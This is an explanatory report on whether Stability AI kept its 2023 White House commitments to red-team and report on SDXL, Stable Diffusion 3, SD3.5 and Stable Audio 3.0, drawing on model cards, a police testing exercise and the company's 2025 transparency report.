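# Stability AI's 2023 red-teaming pledge and its testing of SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3 and later models before release

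## What did Stability AI promise in September 2023, and which models does the promise cover?

Stability AI is a British generative AI company best known for Stable Diffusion, a family of image generators. On 12 September 2023 it joined the White House voluntary AI commitments, a list of eight promises that seven other companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, had made in July. One promise was to red-team new models, which means deliberately trying to make a model produce harmful output to find its weaknesses. Another was to publish what the tests found. Stability AI has released several generations of models since then, so its conduct can be compared with the promise. The comparison is difficult because the pledge covers only some models and important parts of its wording are vague.

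### Image generators and open weights

An image generator turns a written description, called a prompt, into a picture. Stable Diffusion models start from random noise and remove it in steps until a picture that fits the prompt remains. A model stores what it has learned in its parameters, or weights, which are numbers that training adjusts. Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) 1.0 was Stability AI's main image model when the company joined the pledge. Its base model has 3.5 billion parameters. A second model, which refines the picture, brings the total to 6.6 billion, according to the company's *Announcing SDXL 1.0*.

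A developer can keep a model's weights on its own servers and let customers send prompts through an API, a connection that lets other software use the model. It can also publish the weights, so that anyone can download, run and modify the model. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) gives SDXL as an example of a model with open weights. Stability AI built its reputation on this kind of release. In *Statement to the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, Brooks, then the company's head of public policy, put downloads of its models at more than 100 million by late 2023.

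Open weights raise the stakes of testing before release. Brooks described four lines of defence against misuse:

1. The developer makes the model safer before release, for instance by filtering unsafe images out of the training data.
2. Whoever hosts the model filters prompts and outputs.
3. The law punishes fraud, abuse and the like.
4. Detection tools catch harmful content as it spreads.

A company that keeps its weights private controls the first two. If it finds a problem a month after launch, it can tighten a filter or withdraw the model. A company that has published its weights can do this only on its own service. People who run the model on their own computers can leave the filters off, and a corrected version doesn't change the copies they have already downloaded. Stanford CRFM, the research centre behind the Kapoor paper's web page, notes that nobody can monitor or moderate the downstream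 use of open models. A test result can therefore change every copy only if the developer acts on it before publishing the weights.

Brooks argued for open models on the grounds that outside researchers can examine them directly, find vulnerabilities and develop fixes, whereas with a closed model they have to trust the developer. That is a real advantage for finding problems, but most outsiders can examine a model only after its weights are released.

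### What the pledge asks for

The full text that Stability AI joined is the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*. Two of its eight commitments bear directly on testing.

Commitment 1 is to "internal and external red-teaming of models or systems". Internal red-teaming is the work of a company's own staff, and external red-teaming the work of outsiders. Companies promise to develop a "multi-faceted, specialized, and detailed red-teaming regime" for all major public releases of new models within scope, and to draw on independent domain experts in doing so. They also promise to give significant attention to five areas:

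- biological, chemical and radiological risks, such as help with making weapons
- cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities
- the effects of connecting a model to tools and other systems, including physical ones
- a model's capacity to copy itself
- societal risks, such as bias and discrimination

The White House added a qualifier for the September signatories that the July companies did not have. The five areas count only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". This removes most of the list for an image generator, which cannot copy itself and is little use to someone designing a pathogen, though bias is clearly still relevant.

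The list oddly omits non-consensual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which are among the most serious harms an image generator can do. The pledge covers them only through the heading of commitment 1, which names "misuse" as the first area for red-teaming, and through a general promise in commitment 7 to work on "protecting children". A company could test an image model for bias alone, the one listed area that obviously applies, without testing for either of these harms.

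Under Commitment 6, companies promise to publish a report for every significant new model release within scope. Each report should include the safety evaluations conducted, the model's significant limitations, a discussion of societal risks such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing (red-teaming), not just a statement that testing took place. The only explicit exception is for information about dangerous capabilities that would be irresponsible to disclose. Under Commitment 1, companies also promise to disclose their red-teaming and safety procedures in these reports. The White House prescribed no format or deadline, so a model card (a document published with a model describing its uses, limits and risks) could serve as the report if it contained all of this information.

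### Must the testing come before release?

According to the White House fact sheet of 12 September 2023, each company, including Stability AI, promised that its own staff and independent experts would test its systems "before their release". Law firms reported this promise to their clients, for example in Akin Gump's *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023).

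The full September text does not contain the words "before their release". Commitment 1 ties red-teaming to major releases without specifying which comes first. The September text also lacks the preamble that opened the July document, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), about a duty to make products safe "before introducing them to the public".

Even so, the pledge is better read as requiring testing before release. Commitment 6 refers to adversarial testing "conducted to evaluate the model's fitness for deployment", which would make little sense after deployment. Commitment 4, on rewards for outsiders who report flaws, refers to weaknesses that may remain "even after robust red-teaming", which implies that red-teaming comes first. The practical reason already given also supports this reading for models with open weights. A company could still read the promise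 more narrowly because it doesn't explicitly say "before release", and nobody is responsible for correcting that reading.

### Legal status

The commitments are not law. Jones Day's *Leading Technology Companies Agree To White House's AI Safeguards* (2023) called the July round "non-binding", and nothing in the September text suggests otherwise. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that the White House created no mechanism to monitor what companies did, and that voluntary measures carry no penalties for non-compliance. It also notes that only commitment 6 includes a promise to make information public. A company could therefore keep much of the pledge without leaving anything an outsider could check.

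The companies intended the commitments to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". The clause doesn't specify a country or define "substantially", so people could disagree about when the commitments end. Wang and colleagues observe that the Biden administration's executive order on AI was later rescinded, but the companies' commitments were not undone.

### The scope clause

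In the full text, commitments that mention particular models apply only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current most advanced model produced by the company". But the fact sheet reads as if the promises covered all of a company's AI systems. In July, CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, had pointed out the same kind of difference between fact sheet and full text.

The July commitments, though, covered only models more powerful than "the current industry frontier", and named GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and, for image generation, DALL-E 2. A company some way behind the leaders could keep releasing models that the commitments didn't cover. The September wording compares a new model with the same company's earlier ones. This is probably stricter for Stability AI, since a new image model need only beat the company's own previous best to be covered, whatever OpenAI or Google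 has released.

The pledge leaves three things unclear. It doesn't define "overall more powerful", and a model can be faster than its predecessor but worse at drawing hands. "Current" could mean as of September 2023 or as of each new release, in which case the standard for comparison would rise as the company's models improved. "Most advanced model" could refer to one model for the whole company or one for each kind of output. The July text hinted at the second reading by giving image generation its own benchmark.

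For images, the starting benchmark is SDXL 1.0, which Stability AI called its "flagship image model". On 29 November 2023, Amazon's cloud business, AWS (2023), still described it as the most advanced model in the Stable Diffusion suite. The table shows how the clause applies to SDXL and five later releases.

| Model | Release | In scope? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL 1.0 | 26 July 2023 | Clearly out | Released almost seven weeks before the pledge; it is the benchmark |
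| SDXL Turbo | 28 November 2023 | Arguable, probably out | Much faster than SDXL, but with smaller and less detailed images |
| Stable Diffusion 3 (SD3) | Preview 22 February 2024; API 17 April 2024 | Clearly in | The company called it its most capable image model |
| SD3 Medium | 12 June 2024 | Arguable, probably in | Presented as an advance on earlier open models, but smaller than the largest SD3 |
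| SD3.5 | 22 October 2024; Medium version 29 October | Large clearly in; Large Turbo and Medium arguable | The company called Large the most powerful in the family |
| Stable Audio 3.0 | 20 May 2026 | Arguable | Better than earlier audio models, but hard to compare with an image model |

SiliconANGLE's *Stability AI launches text-to-image model Stable Diffusion XL 1.0* (2023) gives the first date. Because SDXL is out of scope, the pledge did not require Stability AI to red-team it or report on it, and any testing the company did was its own choice.

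SDXL Turbo is a distilled model that Stability AI trained to reproduce in one step what SDXL does in about fifty. The case for including it in the pledge rests on the company's own blind comparisons. In Stability AI's *Introducing SDXL Turbo*, human evaluators preferred four-step Turbo to fifty-step SDXL for both prompt-following and image quality. But Turbo's images are 512 by 512 pixels, while SDXL's are 1024 by 1024. Maginative's *Stability AI Unveils SDXL Turbo for Real-Time Text-to-Image Generation* adds that Turbo cannot render legible text and sometimes fails on faces. HyScaler's *SDXL Turbo*, which reproduces the company's launch post of 28 November, describes it as a complement to SDXL, not a replacement. Whether the pledge covers Turbo depends on the word "overall", and overall it looks like a faster SDXL with some losses.

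SD3 is a clearer case. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion 3* announced a preview of "our most capable text-to-image model", a suite of models with 800 million to 8 billion parameters. SiliconANGLE's *Stability AI announces early preview of Stable Diffusion 3 text-to-image model* (2024) places the announcement in 2024. The preview offered only a waitlist, so it was arguably not yet a "major public release". The API launch was one, and SiliconANGLE's *Stable Diffusion 3 now available via API providing access to developers* (2024) dates it to 17 April. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion 3 API Now Available* reported that the model equalled or beat DALL-E 3 and Midjourney v6 at rendering text and following prompts. If that is right, SD3 was probably also more capable than DALL-E 2, the image benchmark in the July text.

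SD3 Medium matters most because it was the first SD3 model whose weights anyone could download. The Next Web's *Stability AI launches Stable Diffusion 3* (2024) reported its launch on 12 June. It has 2 billion parameters, and larger SD3 models were already running on the company's own services, so SD3 Medium falls short of the pledge's threshold if that threshold rises with each release. Four months later, Stability AI conceded in *Introducing Stable Diffusion 3.5* that the release "didn't fully meet our standards".

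There are good reasons to read the pledge as covering SD3 Medium. If the benchmark is SDXL, as it was on the day of the pledge, Stability AI's own marketing ranks SD3 Medium above it. *Announcing the Open Release of Stable Diffusion 3 Medium* called the model the "most advanced text-to-image open model yet", which makes it hard for the company to argue later that the model was too weak to need testing. In February, Stability AI had also described the preview as a way to improve safety "ahead of an open release", so it evidently regarded the download as the next stage of the same launch. It would be perverse for the pledge to cover the preview, which the company could still withdraw, but not the download, which it couldn't.

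For SD3.5, the only doubt is whether the pledge covers the smaller models in the family. Large has 8.1 billion parameters, Large Turbo is a distilled version of it, and Medium, released a week later, has 2.5 billion. The question wouldn't matter if a report covered the whole family. The release date for SD3.5 comes from SiliconANGLE's *Stability AI releases next-gen open-source Stable Diffusion 3.5* (2024).

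Whether the clause covers Stable Audio 3.0, a family of four music models, three of them with open weights, depends on what the models are compared with. Music Business Worldwide's *Stability AI launches new audio models that can generate 6-minute music tracks* contrasts their tracks of more than six minutes with the three-minute limit of Stable Audio 2.0, so they are in scope if the comparison is with earlier audio models. If it is with everything the company makes, the answer is unclear, because no common scale exists for a song and a picture. The age of the pledge also matters most for this release. This matters in practice because, according to The Decoder, Stability AI has shifted its focus from images towards audio since its founder, Emad Mostaque, left.

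### What would show that the company kept the pledge

Wang and colleagues gave credit only for what companies had documented in public, and acknowledged that a company might keep a promise without publishing any evidence. So silence does not prove that no testing took place. For a model within scope, however, silence is a failure in its own right, because commitment 6 is a promise to publish. Evidence that settled the matter for a given model would include:

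- Who tested it: company staff and also outside experts, named or at least described well enough to show that they were independent.
- What they tested for: bias and the kinds of misuse an image model invites, with the method. For CSAM, which is generally illegal to create even in a test, this means saying which lawful substitute the testers used.
- When they tested, and on which version. A test of the API with its filters on reveals little about weights that people can run without them.
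- What they found: how often attempts to produce harmful output succeeded, what the company changed as a result, and what it left unsolved.
- Where the company published all this, in a report or model card that identifies the model by name.

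## What testing of SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3 before release is on record, and did it delay SD3?

Stability AI published many test results for SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3 (SD3), but they measure image quality, not how easily someone could misuse the models. The company documented no red-teaming of SDXL. It claims both internal and external testing of SD3, and names one outside tester, a British police unit. There is little evidence that this testing delayed SD3's release.

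### SDXL

Stability AI released SDXL in stages. It opened a beta version on 13 April 2023, and within about two months nearly 7,000 people on its Discord server had made more than 700,000 images. In June it released SDXL 0.9, which anyone could try on the company's Clipdrop website. Researchers who wanted the weights had to apply with an academic email address and accept a research-only licence. Stability AI said in its launch post that this stage was for collecting feedback and refining the model before the open release.

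That would have been a good time for red-teaming, since the company could still change the model and knew who had asked for the weights. But the company describes using the stage to improve quality. In its press release for version 1.0, Stability AI said that test data from the 0.9 stage had helped developers tune the model, and listed the gains as better colours, contrast, lighting and shadows. Emad Mostaque, then chief executive, told VentureBeat that the company had used the stage for reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its output. He said this let users write shorter prompts. Stability AI also wrote in its launch post that it had "tested" SDXL 1.0 against other models, by which it meant asking people which pictures they preferred.

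In the technical paper *SDXL*, Podell, English and colleagues (2023) asked users to pick their favourite among images from four models. Users chose SDXL with its refiner 48.44% of the time and SDXL alone 36.93%, against 7.91% for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 6.71% for version 2.1. In a second study, paid raters made 17,153 comparisons between SDXL 0.9 and Midjourney 5.1, a closed rival, and judged that SDXL followed the prompt better 54.9% of the time. These are reasonable tests of quality, but they don't measure how SDXL responds to a request for a nude picture of a real person.

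The SDXL paper comes closest to discussing harm in its list of limitations, where Podell and colleagues warn that the training data may have introduced social and racial biases and that the model may make them worse. They don't measure these biases, though they complain in the introduction that closed models make bias hard to assess.

The paper also doesn't state what, if anything, the company removed from the training set, which it describes as "internal", though it does show how large the images were. According to CXOToday's *Stability AI's Text-to-Image Model*, which summarises a TechCrunch article, Joe Penna of Stability AI said that the company had filtered "unsafe" images out of the training data and added warnings for problematic prompts. In December 2023, Justin Maier, the chief executive of Civitai, a site where people share modified versions of Stable Diffusion, blamed SDXL's poor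 rendering of bodies on the removal of adult content, according to 404 Media's *Stable Diffusion 3's Disastrous Launch Could Change the AI Landscape Forever*. Some filtering probably did take place, since Penna was defending it and Maier was criticising it, but neither of these second-hand accounts gives its extent.

Stability AI may have red-teamed SDXL without publishing anything about it, and the pledge didn't apply to this model.

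### What the company claims for SD3

Stability AI had joined the pledge by the time it announced SD3 on 22 February 2024, and its announcements now had a section on safety. In the February announcement, the company wrote that it had introduced "numerous safeguards" for the preview, which it did not name, and that safety work ran from training through testing to deployment. In April, it repeated most of this text in its post announcing the API and added no detail.

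In its June post on SD3 Medium, the first version with open weights, Stability AI made the new claim that it had "conducted extensive internal and external testing of this model". The company edited the post on 5 July, but the sentence was already there, since 404 Media had quoted it during the row over the model's original licence. The claim matches the pledge's two kinds of red-teaming, internal and external, but the post doesn't identify the testers or give their methods or results, and "testing" could include tests of picture quality.

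The company was more specific about its training data. Esser, Kulal and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*, describe three filters under the heading "Pre-Training Mitigations":

- Software that detects sexual content removed explicit images.
- A rating system removed images that it scored as unattractive.
- A clustering method removed near-duplicates, because a model that sees the same picture many times is more likely to reproduce it.

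Only the filter for sexual content deals directly with the misuse at issue here. Esser and colleagues justify it by saying that filtering data effectively limits what a model can do. This is sensible, particularly for open weights, because users can switch off a prompt filter, but filling a gap in what the model has learned takes retraining on new images. The section doesn't give the threshold for calling an image explicit or the number of images removed.

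Filtering also doesn't replace testing, because detection software misses some unwanted images, and the way to find out how much it missed is to try to get the finished model to produce such images. The paper's main text reports no such attempt. Its evaluations cover how well the model follows prompts, how attractive its pictures are and how accurately it spells.

Stability AI described safety measures beyond filtering in its FAQ for the June release, *Stable Diffusion 3 Medium*. It wrote that it had added "embedded safeguards" and trained the model to resist requests that broke its usage policy, but didn't explain how. A likely answer is in its *Annual Integrity Transparency Report*, published in 2025 and covering April 2024 to April 2025. There the company described adjusting its models before release with extra training and "safety LoRAs" (small sets of added weights that change a model's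 behaviour), guided by red-teaming results. The description is general, so it doesn't establish which of these steps Stability AI used on SD3.

### The police exercise

The transparency report also contains the only account of a named outsider testing SD3 before release. Stability AI worked with the Online CSEA (child sexual exploitation and abuse) Covert Intelligence Team (OCCIT), a UK law enforcement unit. According to the company, the unit red-teamed SD3 "prior to release" and could not generate any CSAM.

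This is better evidence than the general claim of external testing. OCCIT is independent of the company and specialises in the harm it was testing for. It also apparently tried to generate CSAM directly, whereas the company's own staff use prompts for adult content as a proxy. The risk was real, as earlier versions of Stable Diffusion and customised models built on them had made it easy to generate CSAM, according to 404 Media. It also reported that the public dataset used to train those versions contained more than a thousand verified instances of CSAM.

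But the account is the company's own, it takes up one sentence, and it leaves out most of what a reader would need to judge the result. The most obvious omission is the number of attempts, without which "none" means little. If testers make *n* independent attempts and all of them fail, a standard rule of thumb is that the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. That limit is 10% after 30 failures and 0.1% after 3,000. Real testers learn from each failure, so the rule is only a rough guide.

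The meaning of OCCIT's result also depends on which model it tested. The larger SD3 models were available only through the company's API and apps, where filters could block prompts and pictures. If the unit tested SD3 that way, the filters may have blocked some prompts or pictures, and the result would be weak evidence about the 2-billion-parameter model that people could download in June. "Release" could also mean the preview, the API or the weights.

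Testing the original weights also wouldn't cover modified models. People routinely retrain Stable Diffusion on their own images, and 404 Media pointed out that they could put adult content back into SD3 this way. The transparency report doesn't mention whether OCCIT tried retraining the model.

### Was there a delay?

Nearly four months passed between the announcement of SD3 and the release of any weights.

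| Date in 2024 | Event | What the company said about the wait |
|---|---|---|
| 22 February | Preview announced, with a waitlist | The preview would help improve "performance and safety" before an open release |
| 24 February | Mostaque promises a new version within days | The company would then invite people in "to improve it further" |
| March | Research paper published; Mostaque steps down | The paper promised public weights, without a date |
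| 17 April | API launched | Work on the model was continuing; weights would follow "soon" |
| 3 June | Release date announced | Weights would arrive on 12 June |
| 12 June | SD3 Medium weights released | Larger versions remained on the company's services |

Mostaque's February post appears in an article in Creative Bloq, a design magazine. Christian Laforte, the company's co-chief executive and chief technology officer, made the June announcement on stage, The Decoder (2024) reported.

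It's debatable whether this counts as a delay. Stability AI set no release date in February, so it didn't miss one. SD3 took 111 days to go from preview to open weights, and SDXL had taken 104 days from beta to open weights. The comparison is rough, because SDXL's beta was already in wide use while SD3's preview began as a waitlist, but it's still hard to argue that something unusual held SD3 up. The case for a delay is stronger for the larger models. The February announcement covered models of up to 8 billion parameters, and the company published no weights of that size until SD3.5 Large in October.

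The main evidence that safety caused the wait is the February announcement, in which Stability AI gave safety as one purpose of the preview. But the company put performance first and added "as with previous models", which makes the phase sound routine. Mostaque's post mentions improvement but not safety, and the April post mentions further work on the model without linking it to safety. No known statement by Mostaque, Laforte or other staff attributes the wait to safety testing, so the claim that such testing delayed SD3 is an inference. A date for the OCCIT exercise would help, because if the unit did its work in May, for example, the company may well have been waiting for the result.

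There is better evidence that the model wasn't finished. Stability AI was still working on it in April. In July, a month after publishing the weights, the company admitted in its *License Update* that SD3 Medium was "still a work in progress".

Turmoil at the company may have contributed. Mostaque left in March, between the preview and the API launch. Fortune (2024) reported that month that he had fallen out with two of the company's main investors, Coatue and Lightspeed. According to 404 Media, many of the researchers who created Stable Diffusion had also left by late June, when new investors provided what The Information called a "lifeline". Losing the people who best understood the model would plausibly slow work on it, but this is also an inference, and the API launch went ahead within weeks of Mostaque's departure.

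Stability AI probably held back SD3's weights mainly because it was still working on the model's quality. Safety work may have overlapped with this work, but there is no published evidence that the company would have released the weights sooner without it.

### Did removing adult content spoil SD3 Medium?

SD3 Medium was strikingly bad at drawing people. Users who asked for a woman lying on grass got tangled limbs, and the Stable Diffusion forum on Reddit filled with pictures of mangled hands and upside-down bodies. By the next day, according to PetaPixel's *Stable Diffusion 3 AI Makes Eldritch Body Horror Abominations* (2024), some users were blaming the company's "censorship". If they were right, a safety measure had badly damaged the product, and other developers would have a reason to filter less.

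The theory is plausible because a model learns what bodies look like from examples, and a filter for explicit images removes many of the pictures that show anatomy most clearly. An overcautious filter would also discard harmless pictures, such as people in swimwear or lying down. Esser and colleagues confirm that the company filtered out explicit content. Maier also blamed "safety", by which he meant protecting Stability AI from liability. He had an interest in the matter, since Civitai depends heavily on adult content and holds that training on it improves models.

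The company's explanation fits the theory but doesn't confirm it. In *License Update* it attributed the faults mainly to body poses and words that were "too rarely seen in the training set". Overfiltering would produce that shortage, but so would a collection that had few such pictures to begin with. The other two filters could also have contributed, for instance if the rating system gave low scores to ordinary snapshots of people lying about. The company didn't mention filtering, and it didn't respond to 404 Media's request for comment. 404 Media's reporter didn't know whether the theory was true.

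SDXL is a problem for the theory that filtering the training data made SD3 Medium worse. Penna and Maier both indicated that Stability AI had also filtered SDXL's training data, yet many users considered SD3 Medium a big step backwards from earlier models. Filtering can explain the difference only if it was stricter for SD3 or did more damage to a smaller model. Either is possible, but Stability AI hasn't published the thresholds needed to compare the filtering of the two models.

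A different safety measure may also have contributed to the problem. 404 Media reported that some users got images with better anatomy by putting adult terms in the negative prompt, a list of things the model should avoid. If the only problem were pictures missing from the training data, this shouldn't have helped much, because the model would have had little nudity to avoid. One speculative explanation is that the extra training meant to make SD3 Medium resist unsafe requests also made it distort anything resembling nudity, and the negative prompt steered it away from that. Testing this would require training two copies of the model, one with the filter and one without, and comparing each before and after the safety training. Neither side in the dispute has produced such a comparison.

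It is clearer why the company didn't expect the problem. It said its initial testing had found SD3 Medium much better than SDXL in most cases on following prompts, diversity, detail and overall quality. In the research paper, an SD3 model of about the same size as Medium scored 0.62 on GenEval, a standard benchmark, and SDXL scored 0.55. But GenEval checks whether a picture contains the right objects in the right numbers, colours and positions, and none of its categories covers anatomy, so a model could score well and still draw bodies badly. The company missed a fault in one of the most common subjects people ask for, which is a good reason not to take the word "extensive" on trust, although the safety tests may have been better designed than the quality tests.

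In July the company promised a much improved version "in the coming weeks", but SD3.5 didn't arrive until October, more than three months later. The company said it had chosen to develop the model further "instead of a quick fix", SiliconANGLE reported. It illustrated the announcement with a picture of a woman lying on grass, a joke at its own expense that PetaPixel's *Stable Diffusion 3.5 Can Generate Pictures of Women Lying Down on Grass* (2024) took as a reply to the critics. One selected picture doesn't show how often the new models get bodies right or settle the argument about filtering. The new Medium model was also larger than the old one, and the company had had four more months to work on it, so any improvement could have come from loosening the filter or from training a larger model better with the same filter.

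## What do the model cards and the transparency report reveal about testing?

The model cards that Stability AI publishes with each release contain no red-teaming results. Its 2025 transparency report, which covers all its models together, contains two favorable-looking figures on child safety, 100% and 0%, but they mean little without details that the company left out.

### The model cards

The table compares the model cards for four releases. The card for *Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium*, the smaller SD3.5 model, describes the testing in the same words as the card for Large.

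| | SDXL 1.0 | SD3 Medium | SD3.5 Large | Stable Audio 3.0 Medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harms tested | None mentioned | Child sexual abuse, extreme violence and gore, explicit content, non-consensual nudity | "Certain harms" | None mentioned |
| Safety testers | None mentioned | Internal and external, unnamed | Not stated | None mentioned |
| Safety test method | None | "Structured evaluations" and red-teaming | "Structured evaluations" and red-teaming | None |
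| Test languages | Not stated | Mainly English | Mainly English | Not stated |
| Red-teaming results | None | None | None | None |
| Stated limits | Mostly picture quality; one sentence on bias | Output may be biased or harmful; tests may miss some harms | Filters and tests may miss some harms | None |
| Child safety section | No | No | No | No |

The *SD-XL 1.0-base Model Card* provides a baseline because Stability AI released SDXL before joining the pledge. Its only evaluation is a chart of which images users preferred. Most of the stated limits concern quality, such as trouble drawing a red cube on top of a blue sphere. The card also suggests that researchers use SDXL, whose weights were already public, to study how to deploy potentially harmful models safely.

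The SD3 Medium card is much better. In it, Stability AI wrote that its evaluation included internal and external red-teaming for "specific, severe harms", and gave the four examples in the table. The company therefore claims that both staff and outsiders tested for harm, including child sexual abuse. The launch post had left this unclear, because "extensive internal and external testing" could have meant tests of picture quality.

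The claim of testing is unsupported, because the card doesn't identify an outside tester or give any results. The card also doesn't list bias among the harms tested, although bias is on the pledge's list, and only warns that output may be biased. Stability AI recommends that developers who build on the model do their own testing. A failure rate for each harm would have helped them decide where to start, without revealing how to misuse the model.

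Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large* model card, as copied on the hosting service Replicate, reuses most of this text but omits the informative parts. It replaces the list of harms with "certain harms" and drops the phrase "internal and external" and both warnings about biased output. The typo "TAll developers" seems to be left over from one of those warnings, because in the SD3 Medium card a sentence beginning "The model may" comes just before "All developers".

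There are innocent explanations. The company may have wanted one text for several models. It may also have stopped using outside testers, but the card doesn't show whether it did. The pledge clearly covers SD3.5 Large and may not cover SD3 Medium, yet the public knows less about how SD3.5 Large was tested. The European Open Source AI Index notes that the card is mainly about running the model.

The card for Stable Audio 3.0 Medium doesn't mention safety testing, but Stability AI's *Stable Audio 3 Medium* covers copyright in detail. It gives the number of training recordings (1,278,902) and explains how the company screened those from Freesound, a sound-sharing site. Software flagged recordings with at least 30 seconds of likely music, using a threshold of 0.15, and a content-detection company then checked them for copyrighted material. Stability AI hasn't published the threshold it used to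 filter explicit images out of SD3's training data.

So the company can document a filter properly when it has a reason to, and for music it has strong commercial reasons. The Decoder's *Stability AI launches Stable Audio 3.0 with up to six-minute tracks* notes that Stability AI's rivals Suno and Udio face copyright lawsuits, and that Stability AI presents its licensed data as a way to avoid such suits. Universal, Sony and Warner invested in the company in August 2026, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Universal, Sony, Warner join $76M funding round in Stability AI*.

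In the technical report *Stable Audio 3*, Evans, Parker and colleagues (2026) had 14 people rate the sound quality, musicality and relevance of the output, and measured speed and fit to the prompt, but they describe no test for harm. The company's launch post, *Meet Stable Audio 3.0, the model family built for artistic experimentation* (Marshall, 2026), doesn't describe one either.

These models are poor tools for faking someone's voice, so they may have needed little testing. They make instrumental music and sound effects, and Stability AI's guide, *Stable Audio 3 Model*, states that they aren't designed for speech. But this argument isn't in the card, and bias is relevant to music too. The company admitted in *Stable Audio Open 1.0*, the card for an earlier model, that its training data didn't represent all cultures equally and that the model handled some musical styles better than others.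 Stable Audio 3.0 uses the same 472,618 Freesound recordings plus a larger licensed collection, so the problem may well persist, but its card no longer includes the warning.

### The cards and the company's promises

The SD3 Medium card covers part of what commitment 6 requires by mentioning evaluations, listing some limitations and briefly mentioning bias. The SD3.5 Large card covers only evaluations and limitations, in general terms. Neither card includes the evaluation results, which an outsider would need to judge the cards' other statements.

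Much of the White House pledge is open to interpretation, but Stability AI made a specific, checkable promise in April 2024, when it joined the child-protection nonprofit Thorn and other companies in a set of commitments on child safety. Stability AI's *Generative AI Principles to Prevent Child Sexual Abuse* commits the company to "incorporate a child safety section into our model cards", detailing the steps taken to prevent misuse. None of the three later cards in the table has one. The SD3 Medium card, published two months after the promise, does name child sexual abuse as a harm that testers looked for, but the SD3.5 Large card doesn't mention children. A music model arguably has little to put in such a section, but that doesn't excuse leaving it out of the image models' cards.

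Stability AI kept its April 2024 promise to publish a transparency report in 2025. In it, the company admitted falling short on another promise, to mark every image and video with data showing that AI made it. It attaches this data to output from its API but hasn't built this into its openly released models.

### What the transparency report describes

The report sets out a process in roughly this order:

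1. Staff choose and filter the training data. They avoid adult websites and the dark web, and use classifiers to remove explicit images.
2. The company's Integrity team red-teams the model, with internal and external experts.
3. If the testers find a harmful capability, the company trains the model further to remove it.
4. The company releases the model. On its own API, it also filters prompts and outputs.

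This is the right order for open weights, but the check on the training data was limited. The company looked for CSAM by comparing training data with lists of hashes (digital fingerprints of known abuse images) from Thorn and the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity. It found no matches, but it checked only "a subset" of the data, of unstated size, and a hash list can't reveal images that nobody has catalogued. The company also reports the "number of instances" found as "0%", a small error that lowers confidence in its other percentages.

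Between April 2024 and April 2025, Stability AI red-teamed 100% of its generative models for the ability to produce CSAM or related exploitation material, and found problems in 0% of them. The testers used prompts for adult nudity and sexual activity as a legal substitute.

Both figures are shares of models, but the report doesn't give the number of models or the number of prompts used to test each one. It's also unclear which models count. The report covers video, image, 3D and audio models, yet the company describes the audio from its API as free of child-exploitation risks. Either testers tried prompts about nudity on the audio models too, or "100%" means only the models that the company thought worth testing.

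The missing pass mark matters more. Suppose testers send a model 1,000 prompts and get five explicit images. The model passes if the company allows a rate of up to 1% and fails if it allows none. If ten models all performed like this, the headline figure would be 0% or 100% depending on that choice.

The meaning of the 0% also depends on when the company counted, because under its own process a model that fails gets more training before release. If the figure describes models after that training, it shows only that the company didn't release models that were still failing its test. A 0% on first attempts would be a much stronger result, since it would mean that no model needed fixing for this problem all year. The company writes that it found no issues "as a result of this stress-testing", which suggests first attempts but doesn't settle the matter. Elsewhere in the report it writes that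 red-teaming guides its safety training, so the testers presumably found something, though it may have concerned other harms.

The Tech Coalition, an industry body that works against online child abuse, warns against reading such numbers without context. Its guidance, *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* (2026), explains that a company may report more failures because its testers have become better at finding them. By the same logic, a weak test can make an unsafe model look safe. The guidance also notes that the significance of 500 harmful outputs depends on whether they came from 1,000 attempts or 10 million, and it advises readers to treat missing context as a limit on what the results can support. It recommends realistic tests, which may involve several languages and multi-step interactions, whereas Stability AI tested SD3 Medium and SD3.5 mainly in English.

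The coalition published this guidance in July 2026, so Stability AI couldn't have followed it in 2025. But by the coalition's standard, the 0% shows little more than that the company ran some test and every model passed. The Tech Coalition's *Transparency reporting for generative AI*, also from 2026, encourages developers to break down their red-teaming outcomes and explain what their metrics mean. It nevertheless lists Stability AI's child safety page as an example of members' "robust" reporting. Member companies, including Stability AI, fund the coalition, so this is not an independent endorsement.

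The report's other figures give little information about the models. Stability AI made 13 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US body that collects them, and at least some seem to concern images that users tried to upload. The company received no user reports of models producing abuse material. That is weak reassurance about open-weight models, since people who make such images on their own computers have no reason to report themselves. By August 2026, Stability AI put total downloads of Stable Diffusion models at more than 350 million.

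### Why testers use adult content as a proxy

A tester who got a model to produce CSAM would generally break the law, and keeping the image as evidence could be another offence. Developers therefore test for something legal that should indicate the same capability.

In November 2025, the British government proposed allowing ministers to authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations to test models for this capability directly. US federal law had no comparable exemption at the time. In July 2026, the Tech Coalition still described legal limits on what testers could generate or possess and asked policymakers to help create legal conditions for robust testing, so direct testing had evidently not become routine. As of November 2026, Stability AI's safety page, *Stable Safety*, doesn't mention any authorisation to test models this way. During the period the transparency report covers,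 the obvious lawful route was to work with the police, as the company did with OCCIT on SD3.

The argument for testing adult sexual content as a proxy for CSAM is that image models can combine things they learned separately. In its April 2024 principles, Stability AI explained that a model trained on both adult sexual content and ordinary pictures of children may be able to combine the two, and it promised to keep them apart in its training data for this reason. A model that can't depict adult sexual content should therefore be less able to produce CSAM.

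That inference is reasonable, but it can fail. Some abusive images contain no nudity, and if abuse images ended up in the training data, a model may have learned from them directly. Safety training can also teach a model to avoid certain requests without removing what it has learned, so it may pass a test in English and fail when someone words the request differently.

A model can also fail the proxy test without being able to produce CSAM, and the surest way to pass is to remove a lot of legal content from the training data. Some users blamed this kind of filtering for the mangled bodies in SD3 Medium's images.

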